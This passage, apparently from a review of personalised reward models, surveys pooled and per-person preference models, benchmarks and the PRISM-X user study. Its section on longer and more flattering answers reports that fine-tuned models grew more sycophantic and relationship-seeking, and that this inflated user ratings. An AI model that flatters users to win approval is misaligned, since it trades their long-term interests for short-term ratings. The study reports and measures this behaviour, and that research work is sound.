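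Pooled models can also work reasonably well when these conditions don't hold. Shirali and colleagues simulated three types of raters, who preferred long, short or medium-length conversations. An ordinary reward model that ignored the types picked the answer with the higher average benefit in 89.6% of test cases. Using only judgments on which all three types agreed raised this to 93.9%. That improvement is modest for a method that needs much more information, although real preferences are more complicated than a liking for a certain length.

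Dividing real raters into groups helped even less in a small experiment by Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), reported in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*. They used 21 people's comparisons of text summaries to fit one model to everybody and a separate model to each of two groups of people with similar preferences. The pooled model identified the preferred summary 52.1% of the time, and the group models 53.2% and 52.7%. All three did barely better than guessing, so this is weak evidence about how much grouping people could help a better model.

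A system sometimes has to give everyone the same answer, because it has no information about the user or because personalisation would be undesirable. Shirali and colleagues mention cases in which a widely accepted standard of truth or safety matters more than individual preferences. Even then, knowing which raters gave which judgments helps developers estimate the average benefit. But whether to maximise that average or give more weight to disadvantaged people is a policy decision that preference data cannot settle.

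## Reward models fitted to one person from features learned on others

A separate reward model for each user would avoid the losses that come from merging raters, but a reward model can have billions of parameters, and few people will answer more than a few dozen comparisons. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a compromise in which everyone shares almost all of the model's parameters and each person has only a short list of numbers of their own.

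The Google DeepMind team illustrates the benefit with a question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. A system that doesn't know who is asking can always give the majority's answer, which disappoints 49% of people every time, or it can give each answer as often as people prefer it, which disappoints everyone about half the time. A system that knows each person's preference can satisfy everyone. This works only if the split comes from stable differences between people, not from individuals wavering between the two answers.

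### Shared features and personal weights

The reward-feature model scores answer y to prompt x for person h as

r_h(x, y) = w_h · φ(x, y)

Here φ(x, y) is a list of features, which are numbers that a neural network computes from the text. The list w_h has one weight for each feature, showing how much the person likes or dislikes it. Putting these scores into the Bradley-Terry formula gives

P(h prefers y to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w_h · (φ(x, y) − φ(x, y′))))

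If p is this probability, and z is 1 when the person preferred y and 0 when they preferred y′, the likelihood of the data is the product of p^z × (1 − p)^(1 − z) over all comparisons. Training adjusts the network and the raters' weights to maximize this product. Developers need to know which comparisons came from the same rater, but not who that rater is, and raters don't have to explain their choices.

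For a new person, developers keep the features fixed and fit only the weights, using the same formula on that person's comparisons. Each comparison supplies the known differences between the two answers' features and a yes-or-no outcome, so this is ordinary logistic regression, and the likelihood has no lower peaks where the fitting could get stuck.

The model is a form of matrix factorisation, because each score is the product of a person's vector and an answer's vector. The Netflix model learned a separate vector for each film from its ratings, but here a neural network computes each answer's vector from its text, so even an answer that nobody has judged has one. The model needs no offset for how generously a person rates overall, because that cancels out when they compare two answers. It still has a cold start problem with new people.

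The Moral Machine model also gave each person weights on shared features, but Kim and colleagues chose its 18 features by hand. They also pulled each person's weights towards the group's average, whereas Barreto and colleagues fit a new person's weights to that person's answers alone.

### An example with two features

Suppose the network has learned two features that roughly correspond to length and formality. Ana compares four pairs of answers that differ only by one unit of length and chooses the longer answer three times. Her best-fitting weight on length is the natural logarithm of 3, or 1.10. She then compares four pairs that differ only by one unit of formality and chooses the more formal answer once, which gives a weight of −1.10. Ben makes the same choices about length but chooses the more formal answer three times out of four.

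Neither of them has seen answers P and Q. P is one unit longer than Q and two units more formal.

| | Weight on length | Weight on formality | P's score minus Q's | Chance of preferring P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1.10 | −1.10 | −1.10 | 25% |
| Ben | 1.10 | 1.10 | 3.30 | 96% |

A pooled model fitted to both people's comparisons would give formality a weight of 0 and predict a 75% chance for each of them.

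If Ana had chosen the longer answer all four times, the likelihood would keep rising as her weight on length grew, so no finite weight would fit best. This often happens when a person has made few comparisons. One remedy is a penalty on large weights, as in matrix factorisation.

Developers also have to choose the number of features. A model with too few cannot represent how raters differ, while one with too many can in effect become a separate reward model for each rater, with features that are no use for anyone else. Developers can also add their own features, such as a measure of safety or factual accuracy.

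### More raters or more answers from each

Barreto and colleagues distinguish between predicting new judgments by the raters in the training data and predicting the judgments of people outside it. To study the second task, they derived a bound on how far a model's error on the training data can differ from its error across the whole population. Suppose m raters, drawn at random, each make n comparisons. For any fixed model, with probability at least 1 − δ,

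|population error − training error| ≤ (1 / 3m) × [g + √(g² + 18gm(A/n + B))]

where g = ln(2/δ). The error is the usual penalty for giving a low probability to what the person chose, capped and rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A is how much the error varies between comparisons by the same person, on average, and B is how much people's average errors differ from each other.

More comparisons per rater reduce A/n but not B. Only adding raters reduces both. For example, let δ be 5%, A be 0.09 and B be 0.01.

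| Raters | Comparisons per rater | Total comparisons | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 0.165 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 0.148 |
| 2,000 | 10 | 20,000 | 0.009 |

Even an unlimited number of comparisons from the 20 raters would leave the bound at 0.148, because 20 people are a small sample of the population.

Developers training a personalised model need enough comparisons per rater to learn which preferences go together, and beyond that should recruit more raters. For a fixed total number of comparisons, the bound is smallest when each rater makes only one, but the data would then be equivalent to anonymous comparisons, which can't show how individuals differ. The bound limits only the gap between the two errors, so both could still be high.

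A second bound compares the fitted model with the best model of its type. If people all agree, the best personalised model is no better than the best pooled one, and finding a good one can take more data because there are more personalised models to choose from. If people disagree, the best personalised model can have a much lower error, which may be worth the extra data. Barreto and colleagues measure the range of models by how many are needed to approximate every model in it. For text, their general estimate of this number is so large that the bound guarantees nothing in practice and is useful mainly for showing which quantities matter.

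### Raters with 13 likes and dislikes

Barreto and colleagues used synthetic raters so that they could control how much the raters disagreed. They started with UltraFeedback, a collection of prompts with pairs of answers, and computed 13 features of each answer, including its length, its proportion of adverbs and how many of its words were synonyms of words in the prompt. Each rater liked or disliked each feature, which allows 8,192 different raters, and always chose the answer with the higher total across the features. The model had no access to these features and had to learn its own from the comparisons.

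In the standard setting, 60 raters judged the training data, and each had a 70% chance of liking any feature. The researchers then fitted a model with 32 learned features to 500 new raters and tested it on pairs of answers not in the training data.

| Comparisons from each new rater | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 54.8% | 57.5% | 58.9% | 70.5% | 76.6% | 77.7% | 79.0% |

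A pooled model was right 62.6% of the time. The personalised model did worse than that with five comparisons or fewer, so the pooled model would have served new raters better. The same pattern appeared in the joke study, and partial pooling might have avoided the problem by starting each person at the average. Accuracy was clearly higher with 50 or more comparisons than with 10, but the size of the gain from 10 to 30 is uncertain because results at 30 varied by several points between runs.

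To test whether the features had to come from a model that distinguished between raters, the team fitted new weights for each person on the pooled model's internal features. Accuracy was 62.9%, hardly better than without personalisation. Training on merged opinions had apparently discarded the information about how people differ.

Two general-purpose language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did no better than chance with ten of a rater's comparisons in their prompts. Barreto and colleagues suspect that the models ignored the examples and chose the answer they would have judged better anyway, a judgment that had little to do with adverbs or synonyms. Examples also did not help with a rater who always chose the answer GPT-4 scored as more helpful. Gemini was right about that rater 63.4% of the time without examples and 62.0% with ten. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may make better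 use of examples.

The personalised model's advantage over the pooled model grew as raters disagreed more. With at least 32 features, its accuracy hardly changed as disagreement rose, while the pooled model's fell. The personalised model also did better at choosing the best answer for each rater from up to 40 answers to a prompt, and its lead grew with the number of answers.

### How real people could differ

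The synthetic raters' preferences are weighted sums of features, as the model assumes. The experiment therefore shows that if preferences have this form, training can recover useful features that weren't specified in advance, and 10 to 30 comparisons are enough to estimate a new person's weights. It can't show whether real people's preferences have this form.

Real raters would make the task harder. The synthetic raters always answered consistently, while people in the kidney studies often departed from their usual answers on close calls. Every new synthetic rater also judged by the same 13 features as the training raters. A real person might care about something that no training rater cared about, and if the model has no feature for that preference, no choice of weights can represent it.

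In other respects the experiment may have been too hard, because each rater's likes were independent of each other. Real tastes may be correlated, which would let a model infer more from each comparison. A weighted sum can also represent complicated preferences, because the network can learn complicated features. For example, a feature can represent wanting short answers to factual questions and long answers to personal ones if many raters share that preference, but the network would have difficulty learning it from only one person.

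As a step towards real preferences, Barreto and colleagues used published reward models as stand-ins for people, eight for UltraFeedback and ten for PersonalLLM, another collection of answers. They trained on all but one stand-in, then fitted the model to 50 comparisons from the one left out. The fitted model matched or beat the pooled model in most cases. This is weak evidence about individuals, because each stand-in was a pooled model of many people's preferences. The researchers also kept only comparisons on which at least three stand-ins disagreed with the majority, which makes personalisation look more useful than it would be on ordinary questions. Their bound also suggests that seven or nine training raters are very few.

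### Inferring a person's vector with a second network

Variational preference learning, which Poddar and colleagues proposed in 2024, doesn't require fitting weights to each new person. A second network, the encoder, reads the person's comparisons and produces a normal distribution over a short vector that describes them. The reward model takes this vector as an extra input and can use it in any way, not only as weights in a sum. Training maximises

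(average log-probability of the person's choices) − β × (distance of their distribution from a standard normal)

where the distance is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The second term pulls everyone towards the same distribution, much like partial pooling.

The method can fail if the encoder produces the same distribution for everyone, because the penalty is then zero and the reward model can still predict the general opinion from the text of the answers. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that this happens in practice. On a simple set of comparisons about pets, with a single prompt, the encoder separated people with different tastes. On more varied prompts, with raters who judged by qualities such as helpfulness or honesty, it put everyone in the same cluster, so the personalised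 model became a pooled one.

They diagnosed the failure by inventing an opposite of each person, who rejected every answer that the person had chosen. When the encoder had failed, the two got nearly identical vectors. When it worked, the average of the opposite's distribution was close to the original with its sign reversed, while the variance stayed the same. Kim and Kim built this pattern into training through a penalty that includes the term

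½ × (1 + cos(μ, μ_opposite))

where μ is the average of the person's distribution and μ_opposite is their opposite's. The term is 0 when the two vectors point in opposite directions and 1 when they point the same way. A similar term keeps the variances alike. They also allowed distributions that are not normal, and made the reward model rely less on a person's vector when the evidence for it was weak.

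Kim and Kim report better predictions, but Wang, Zhao and colleagues later found only a small improvement (*Using Context Is Not Enough*, 2026). They used two small language models and simulated raters of two types. Swap-guided learning was right 52.7% of the time with one model and 50.6% with the other, compared with 49.9% for pooled models.

### Factor models and graphs

In 2025, two other teams published nearly the same design as Barreto and colleagues. Bose and colleagues' LoRe requires a person's weights to be positive and add up to 1, so each person's reward function is a mixture of the same basic ones. This limits how far a few comparisons can shift the estimate, but it also rules out some preferences that unrestricted weights could represent. Shenfeld and colleagues' PReF starts training from a factorisation of the table of comparisons to make training more stable. It also chooses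 which comparisons to show a new person, to reduce the effort required of them. The team tested it in a small experiment with real users.

Chen and colleagues' PAL replaces the weighted sum with an ideal point for each person and assumes that the person prefers the answer closest to it. A weighted sum predicts that someone who likes long answers will always prefer a longer one, unless the network has learned a separate feature for medium length. An ideal point can represent a taste for medium length directly. But PAL builds each ideal point as a mixture of shared prototypes, so it can't accurately represent someone whose taste lies outside their range.

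Graph-based collaborative filtering addresses a different weakness, that people often judge few of the same answers. CoPL (Choi et al., 2025) represents people and answers as points in a graph and links each person to the answers they have judged. A network updates each point's vector using the vectors of its neighbours. After several rounds, information can reach Ana from Cai even if they have judged no answers in common, because each has judged some of the same answers as Ben.

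### Allowing for uncertain weights

Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, criticise factor models for estimating each new person's weights in isolation and for treating the estimate as exact. Their encoder turns each of a person's comparisons into a normal distribution and combines the distributions, giving more influence to those with less variance. In one dimension, for example, an estimate of 2 with a variance of 1 and an estimate of 0 with a variance of 4 combine to give 1.6 with a variance of 0.8. The person's weights depend on how close the combined distribution is to each of several shared distributions learned from everyone's comparisons.

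The method also moves a prediction towards 50% when the basic reward functions disagree. If μ is the weighted average of the score differences they give for two answers, and σ² is the weighted variance of those differences, the predicted probability is

1 / (1 + e^(−μ / √(1 + πσ²/8)))

Suppose one reward function scores an answer 3 points above the alternative and another scores it 1 point below. For someone with equal weights on both functions, the mean difference μ is 1 and the variance σ² is 4, so the predicted chance that they prefer the answer is 65%. If both functions scored it 1 point above, the prediction would be 73%. This discount for disagreement is the same whether the person's taste is mixed or poorly known, since equal weights can represent either.

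Lee and colleagues compared several methods, all with a small language model, on people who were not in the training data. The PersonalLLM users are simulated, while the other two columns use real people's comparisons of summaries (TL;DR) and chatbot answers (PRISM). The figures are the percentage of comparisons each method predicted correctly.

| Method | PersonalLLM, most diverse users | TL;DR, 150 comparisons per training rater | PRISM |
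|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 90.5 | 60.4 | 60.2 |
| Variational preference learning | 86.9 | 56.7 | 58.8 |
| PAL | 89.3 | 60.6 | 60.8 |
| LoRe | 88.6 | 61.0 | 59.7 |
| Lee and colleagues' method | 95.1 | 62.4 | 61.6 |

The new method came first in every comparison, but on PRISM it beat the pooled model by only 1.4 points, and each method's results varied by up to about a point between runs. On data from real people, the older personalised methods were at best marginally better than the pooled model, and sometimes worse. PRISM averages only 5.7 conversations per person, which is very little data for fitting a model. Predictions can also be much less accurate for new people. On PersonalLLM, PReF was right 94.4% of the time for training raters and 81.1% for new ones.

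The predicted probabilities improved more. On PRISM, the average gap between the predictions' confidence and their accuracy fell from 8.4 to 2.7 percentage points. As with privacy settings, better probabilities could help a system decide when to ask the user.

### Does the model use what the person chose?

The simplest way to personalise a reward model is to put a person's past comparisons in its prompt. Wang and colleagues tested whether models trained to work this way use the choices themselves. They reversed every label in the examples, so that the answers a person had chosen appeared as rejected. Although the reversed examples described someone with the opposite taste, on average 86% of the predictions that had been correct stayed the same.

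The models did use the examples. On simulated raters of two types, one model's accuracy on its training data was 48% without examples and 97% with them. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models relied on shortcuts, such as which questions the person had asked before. Such shortcuts can work well on training data but fail on new questions.

Their alternative, preference-aligned test-time training, changes some of the model's parameters for each person. The network represents every answer internally as a vector k. In a simplified version with one adapted layer, a person's examples change the score of a new answer by

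c × Σ (k(chosen) − k(rejected)) · k(new)

where the sum runs over the person's past comparisons and c is a positive constant. A new answer's score rises if it resembles answers the person chose and falls if it resembles those they rejected. Reversing the labels reverses the change exactly, so the choices must have an effect. When Wang and colleagues repeated their test, 78% of the correct predictions changed.

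The calculation also takes little compute, because it doesn't need the repeated weight adjustments that logistic regression usually does. With the smaller of two language models, accuracy was 75.4% on the two simulated types, compared with 53.3% for putting examples in the prompt. A method that combines shared reward functions, as the factor models do, reached 69.6%.

All of these test users were simulated. Results from different papers are also hard to compare, even when their data sets share a name. On PersonalLLM, pooled models were right at least 90% of the time in Lee and colleagues' tests but about 49% of the time in Wang and colleagues', presumably because the two teams built their users and comparisons differently.

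### Benchmarks for personalised judgments

A benchmark for personalised reward models has to separate how well an answer suits one person from its general quality. For *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) took 2,830 questions that came with criteria for what the person asking wanted to know. A language model, Gemini-3-Flash, wrote one answer to each question that met these criteria and one that avoided them. Human annotators rated how well the answers met the criteria on a scale from 1 to 5, giving the first kind about 4.9 and the second about 1.5. Both kinds scored high for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, but not equally. On questions about society and culture, for instance, helpfulness averaged 4.97 for answers that met the criteria and 4.30 for those that avoided them.

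Gemini-3-Flash, which had also written the answers, achieved the highest accuracy in any of the three subject areas, 75.94%. Ma and colleagues take this as evidence that reward models struggle with personalisation. But their main test left out the user's history, because most reward models are not trained to use it, so the figure measures how often a general judgment happens to match what one person wanted. It was above 50% partly because personal criteria overlap with general ones, and the small differences in quality may also have contributed.

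The benchmark is a poor test of methods that learn from several comparisons by the same person, because it has only one question per user. Ma and colleagues had to adapt those methods to include them. Variational preference learning scored between 58% and 67% across the three areas, compared with between 58% and 61% for a pooled model trained on the same data.

*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) used 550 conversations between 50 real users and chatbots. Language models inferred facts about each user, selected those relevant to a new prompt and wrote a personalised answer, and people judged the results of each stage. The models often inferred too much, such as that someone was learning French because they had asked for one translation. They also marked 20–40% more facts as relevant than the human judges did.

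In 54.6% of cases, people judged the personalised answers to be no better than generic ones, although language models acting as judges widely rated them as better. Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models on the human ratings, but the models' predictions correlated only modestly with people's ratings. This may be partly because the annotators disagreed with each other. When they judged whether the inferred facts were justified, their agreement was only 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The conversations came from existing collections, so the annotators were judging inferences about strangers. The PRISM-X experiment instead asked people to judge models fitted to their own earlier choices.

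## The PRISM-X experiment: personalised models judged by the people they were fitted to

Researchers usually test personalised language models on simulated users. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested one on the people whose ratings had trained it. These people had rated language models' answers in late 2023, and 530 of them returned nearly two years later to talk to four models without knowing which was which. They liked the model fitted to their own ratings better than a generic one, but only slightly better than a model trained on everybody's ratings.

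### The ratings from 2023

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected the original data set, described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, from 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and the sample leaned towards white, Western and educated people.

Each participant first wrote instructions for how an AI model should behave, described their values and gave basic facts such as their age and education. They then held six conversations: two on any subject, two on something important to them and two on something controversial. Up to four of the study's 21 language models answered each opening message. Participants rated the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each rating as a score from 1 to 100 but didn't show the number. Participants then continued the conversation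 with the model they rated highest, rating two of its answers at every further turn.

This produced 68,371 ratings from 8,011 conversations, or about 46 ratings per person. More than half of the ratings are for pairs of answers from the same model. These answers were similar in style and content and got closer scores, so they reveal less about a person's taste than answers from different models. The researchers told the models to use at most 50 words, so that participants would not get tired or favour an answer for its length.

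### Ten numbers for each person

For the new experiment, Kirk and colleagues prepared four models based on Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024:

- a generic model with 8 billion parameters, as Meta released it
- a prompted model, which had a description of the participant in its instructions
- a pooled model, trained further on everybody's PRISM ratings
- a personal model, trained on the same ratings but with a vector for each person

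About half of the descriptions for the prompted model contained only demographic facts. The others also included the instructions the participant had written in 2023 and a profile GPT-4o had compiled from the participant's past conversations and choices. About half of the participants got a prompted model with 70 billion parameters instead of 8 billion.

The team trained the pooled model by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a language model on people's comparisons without fitting a separate reward model first. It uses the Bradley-Terry formula and defines the score of an answer as

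score = β × log (new model's probability of writing the answer / original model's probability of writing it)

Training changes the model so that the answers people chose score higher than the ones they rejected. The constant β, here 0.5, controls how far the model drifts from the original. Suppose the new model is twice as likely as the original to write the chosen answer and half as likely to write the rejected one. The scores then differ by 0.5 × log 4, or 0.69, and the formula gives the person's choice a probability of 67%.

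The personal model uses a version of DPO that Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, developed. A language model turns each word or part of a word into a vector before processing it. The personal model also gets ten vectors that correspond to no words, which it processes before the prompt. Taken together, they form the person's vector:

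person's vector = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … + w₁₀V₁₀

Everyone shares the components V₁ to V₁₀, which are learned from all the ratings. Only the ten weights, w₁ to w₁₀, are specific to each person. If one component made answers more formal and another made them more cautious, Ana might have a large weight on the first and a small one on the second. Real components may not have a meaning that anyone can name. The reward-feature models also describe each person by weights on shared features, but they use the weights to score finished answers, whereas here the weights change what the model writes.

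Half of the training objective uses the person's own vector, and the other half uses a generic vector shared by everyone. The generic vector lets the model answer people who have never rated anything. All 530 participants had already given ratings, so the experiment does not show how well the method works for new people.

### Four conversations side by side

In September 2025, each participant completed four rounds. Three covered the same kinds of subject as in 2023, and the fourth was about emotional wellbeing. Participants wrote an opening message, saw all four models' answers and picked the one they liked most. They then talked to all four models for at least two minutes, ranked them and rated each from 0 to 100. They also stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each, though they could not buy one. The models appeared in random positions on the screen under labels such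 as "Model A".

| | Personal | Pooled | Generic | Prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite after one answer | 31.8% | 28.5% | 22.0% | 17.7% |
| Odds of being ranked first after the conversation, relative to generic | 1.70 | 1.60 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Rating, relative to generic | +5.78 | +4.33 | 0 | −3.61 |
| Weekly payment, relative to generic | +$0.43 | +$0.33 | $0 | −$0.22 |

Li and colleagues had reported that their method suits individuals better than prompting or ordinary training on pooled comparisons. With real users, it clearly beat prompting but did not clearly beat pooled training. The difference in first choices between the personal and pooled models was borderline significant. After full conversations, participants ranked the personal model above the pooled one about 51% of the time, which is indistinguishable from a tie. The personal model had a significant lead only in the ratings,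 by 1.46 points out of 100 (95% confidence interval about 0.1 to 2.8).

Even that lead depends on how one treats errors. About 7% of conversations contained an error message in place of an answer, and the pooled model had more of these than the other models. Kirk and colleagues adjusted for the errors statistically. Dropping the affected conversations reduces the personal model's lead to 0.9 points, dropping every round with an error reduces it to 0.7, and dropping every participant who saw one reduces it to 0.4.

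The pooled model therefore achieved about three quarters of the personal model's advantage in ratings over the generic one, without using any information about who gave each rating. Participants also rated how likely each model was to have knowledge of their preferences. The pooled model scored 5.5 points higher than the generic one, and the personal model 7.0 points higher. The prompted model, the only one with a written description of the participant, scored lowest. People apparently judged whether a model was personalised mostly by how much they liked it. After the first answer, the model they preferred was also the one that felt most personalised in 79% of rounds.

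### Why personal vectors added so little

Forty-six ratings may be too few to learn someone's taste. Ten comparisons per person were enough in Barreto and colleagues' experiment, but only with perfectly consistent synthetic raters. Training on PRISM also went through the data only once, so each person's weights changed in response to a few dozen comparisons at most. Those changes may have been too small to make the models behave differently for different people. Lee and colleagues' quite different method also gained little over a pooled model on PRISM, which suggests the data are at least part of the problem. One check would be whether the personal model's lead was larger among participants who gave more ratings in 2023.

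The 50-word limit may also have hidden differences between people. One person may like worked examples and another a list of objections, but 50 words leave little room for either. The models had a similar limit in 2025, so the personal model could have made little use of such preferences even if it had learned them.

People may agree on most of what makes an answer good. In Kirk and colleagues' 2023 survey, participants rated the importance of various qualities from 0 to 100. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89, while alignment with values averaged 54 and its ratings varied much more. Li and colleagues acknowledge that assuming uniform preferences may be reasonable for qualities such as factuality and safety. If people mostly want the same improvements, training on pooled data can provide them.

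In that case, personal vectors should help more on subjects that divide people. In the ratings, the pooled model was ahead by about a quarter of a point in conversations with no set subject, while the personal model led by about 1.8 points in conversations about values and by 2.7 points in those about controversial subjects. These differences between subjects could be due to chance, but they are in the direction we would expect if the average hides small individual benefits.

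A pooled model can also adapt to people without knowing who they are, because their messages contain clues to what they prefer. If people who ask about scripture tend to want reverent answers and people who ask about evolution tend to want citations, the model can learn to answer each kind of question in the preferred way. Kirk and colleagues suggest that this may explain some of the small gap, especially if returning participants raised the same subjects in the same style as before. But the clues are incomplete, because people of many backgrounds raised each subject in the 2023 data, although some groups were more likely to raise certain ones.

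Participants' tastes could have changed between 2023 and 2025, which would have made their vectors out of date. The share who used language models daily rose from 5% to 32%. But 92% agreed that the instructions they had written in 2023 still represented their preferences, though nearly half edited them when invited to. This is only indirect evidence that their ratings would have stayed the same, because the preferences people stated in the original survey correlated only weakly with how they judged actual answers.

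The size and age of the base model limit how far the results apply to current systems. A model with 8 billion parameters may be unable to adapt its answers to many different people or make good use of a written description, and Kirk and colleagues expect prompting to work better with the strongest models. Size alone did not help here, since participants rated the prompted model 6 points lower with 70 billion parameters than with 8 billion.

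The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because everyone talked to the personal model with their own vector. The personal and pooled models also differed in their training objective and in the ten extra vectors, so the small difference in their ratings may not come from information about individual taste. Giving some participants another person's vector would test this more cleanly. If they liked the model just as much, the vectors would have contained nothing useful about the individual.

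### Longer and more flattering answers

Both fine-tuned models wrote longer answers, despite the limit. Their first answers averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the generic model and 262 for the prompted one. Participants tended to prefer longer answers, so Kirk and colleagues repeated their comparisons, correcting for length. The table gives each model's advantage over the generic one.

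| | Personal | Personal, corrected for length | Pooled | Pooled, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of being chosen after one answer | 1.46 | 1.14 | 1.31 | 1.02 |
| Odds of being ranked first | 1.70 | 1.19 | 1.60 | 1.19 |
| Rating | +5.78 | +3.26 | +4.33 | +2.54 |

Because the personal model kept an advantage on all three measures, Kirk and colleagues conclude that adapting to individuals has benefits beyond producing longer text. But the pooled model kept an advantage on two of them without adapting to anyone. The gap between the two fine-tuned models is a better measure of the personal vector's benefit. After the correction, this gap is about 0.7 points in ratings and zero in rankings. The personal model keeps its lead only in first choices.

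The correction also accounts for most of the prompted model's poor results. After the correction, its disadvantage disappears in first choices and rankings, and falls from 3.6 to 2.0 points in ratings. A prompt asking for slightly longer answers might therefore have done much better.

However, correcting for length can remove too much. Some people prefer longer answers because they contain more useful information. People may also have longer conversations with a model because they like it. This second problem doesn't affect the length of the first answer, since the model writes it before the participant has reacted to anything.

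Fine-tuning also changed the style of the answers. The team had GPT-5.4 score every conversation from 1 to 10 on several traits. The fine-tuned models scored 0.50 points higher on sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery) and 0.63 points higher on relationship-seeking, which includes presenting oneself as a friend and claiming to share the user's experiences. They also scored 0.46 points higher on specificity and slightly lower on willingness to take a position.

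Participants gave higher ratings to responses that were more specific, more sycophantic or more relationship-seeking. With length and the other traits held equal, one extra point of specificity went with a rating 4.9 points higher, compared with 2.3 for sycophancy and 1.1 for relationship-seeking. Multiplying each figure by the size of the change in that trait attributes about 2.2 points of the fine-tuned models' advantage to specificity, 1.1 to sycophancy and 0.7 to relationship-seeking. The same calculation gives about 1.9 points for length. Together, these make up roughly 6 of the 6.9 points that separated the two fine-tuned models from the other two. The calculation is crude because it treats correlations as causes, but it suggests that the fine-tuned models improved mainly by doing more of what people in general rate highly. Kirk and colleagues warn that flattery and friendliness can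 raise ratings in a short test while harming people who use a model for months or years.

### GPT-4o in the participants' place

Real participants are expensive, so Kirk and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o could replace them. They gave it each participant's demographic details, self-description and written instructions, and told it to act as that person. In one version, it read the participant's real conversations with the four models and ranked the models. In the other, it talked to the models itself before ranking them.

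On average, the simulated participants agreed closely with the real ones. When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it ranked the four models in the same overall order as people did. When it judged the real conversations, it swapped the personal and pooled models, which people had barely distinguished. The models' estimated strengths correlated with those from the human rankings at 0.98 and 0.99, though a correlation across only four models is weak evidence.

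Predicting individuals was much harder. The measure of agreement, Kendall's tau, compares two rankings of the same models. Four models form six pairs, and tau is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1, and random rankings average 0.

| Compared with the participant's ranking | Average tau | Same favourite |
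|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, judging the real conversations | 0.22 | 40.1% |
| GPT-4o, after its own conversations | 0.11 | 32.3% |
| The participant's own ratings | 0.57 | 68.8% |
| One fixed ranking for everyone | about 0.18 | about 31% |

The participants' own ratings set a high standard, because people gave them shortly after ranking the same conversations. Their agreement with themselves would probably be lower on different days. The last row gives a lower standard, the results of predicting that everybody ranks the models in the order personal, pooled, generic, prompted. Its figures follow from the win rates that Kirk and colleagues estimated. The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-4o, because the fixed order is known only from the human results. GPT-4o had a lower tau than the fixed ranking when it held its own conversations, and only a slightly higher one when it judged the real ones.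 Most of its apparent knowledge of individuals could therefore be knowledge of what people like in general.

GPT-4o also favoured whichever model came first in its prompt. After its own conversations, it ranked the first model best 44.9% of the time and the last model best 7.2% of the time. Real participants had only a slight preference for the model on the far right. Because the order was random, this bias cancelled out in the averages but still distorted the individual rankings.

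The simulated users, played by GPT-4o, tended to raise familiar policy questions such as universal basic income and remote work, while real participants brought up abortion, immigration and recent news. The simulated users also resembled each other far more than real people did, especially when discussing their emotional wellbeing. They were more flattering towards the models, scoring 3.4 out of 10 for sycophancy against 1.2 for real users. In real conversations, a more flattering message from the user tended to precede a more flattering answer, but in simulated ones it tended to precede a less flattering one.

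These results cast doubt on studies that use simulated users to measure how well a method fits individuals. A simulation can rank methods correctly on average while being wrong about most of the people it represents. However, Kirk and colleagues used a simple prompt with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. They point to newer simulators trained to imitate people, which may do better.

### What people accept

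After the conversations, participants considered six ways a model could learn about them. They rated how useful each would be, how much control it would leave them and how comfortable they would feel with it. The three ratings were closely correlated, so Kirk and colleagues averaged them into a single measure of acceptability from 0 to 100.

| The model learns from | Acceptability |
|---|---|
| Instructions the person writes | 75.8 |
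| The person's ratings of its answers | 72.8 |
| The person's full chat history | 64.0 |
| Demographic facts | 60.7 |
| Mood, personality or mental health | 49.7 |
| Facial expressions or eye movements, through a camera | 35.8 |

The two methods that ask people for their preferences averaged 74.2, and the four that infer them from other information averaged 52.5. The gap depends on which methods are included, since the four would average about 58 without the camera. Participants found chat history almost as acceptable as ratings when they considered only its usefulness, but they thought it gave them much less control. They had all volunteered twice for paid studies of AI, so the general public might be less comfortable with any of the methods.

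The personal model learned from each person's own ratings, a method people found nearly as acceptable as written instructions. But it also relied on components learned from strangers' ratings, and none of the survey's six descriptions mentioned other people's data. The survey therefore doesn't show whether people would accept a model that infers their preferences from what others like.

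## Value profiles: describing a person's values in words and predicting their answers

The personal model in PRISM-X described each participant with ten numbers that nobody could interpret. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra et al., 2025) uses a short written description instead. One language model reads some of a person's ratings and lists values that might explain them, and another predicts the person's other ratings from the list. In principle, the person can then read the list and correct any mistakes.

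### From ratings to a profile and back

The model that writes the profile is the encoder, and the model that makes predictions from it is the decoder. The procedure is as follows:

1. Randomly divide each person's ratings into some for writing the profile and some for testing it.
2. Show the profile-writing ratings to the encoder and ask for a list of values or beliefs the person may have. The instructions ask for general beliefs and allow speculation.
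3. Give the decoder the profile and an item from the test ratings. It outputs a probability for each possible rating.
4. Using half of the raters, adjust the decoder so that it gives higher probabilities to the ratings people chose.
5. Measure its predictions on the other half of the raters.

The decoder learns from other people's ratings how people with certain values tend to rate things. The method therefore assumes that people with similar descriptions will give similar ratings. Unlike nearest-neighbour methods, it doesn't need two people to have rated the same items. The researchers left the encoder untrained, partly so that it would keep writing ordinary English. An encoder trained to help the decoder might have developed a code that predicts well but that readers can't understand.

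Google's Gemma 2 wrote a profile of one American survey respondent that included these points, paraphrased here:

- values inclusivity and diversity
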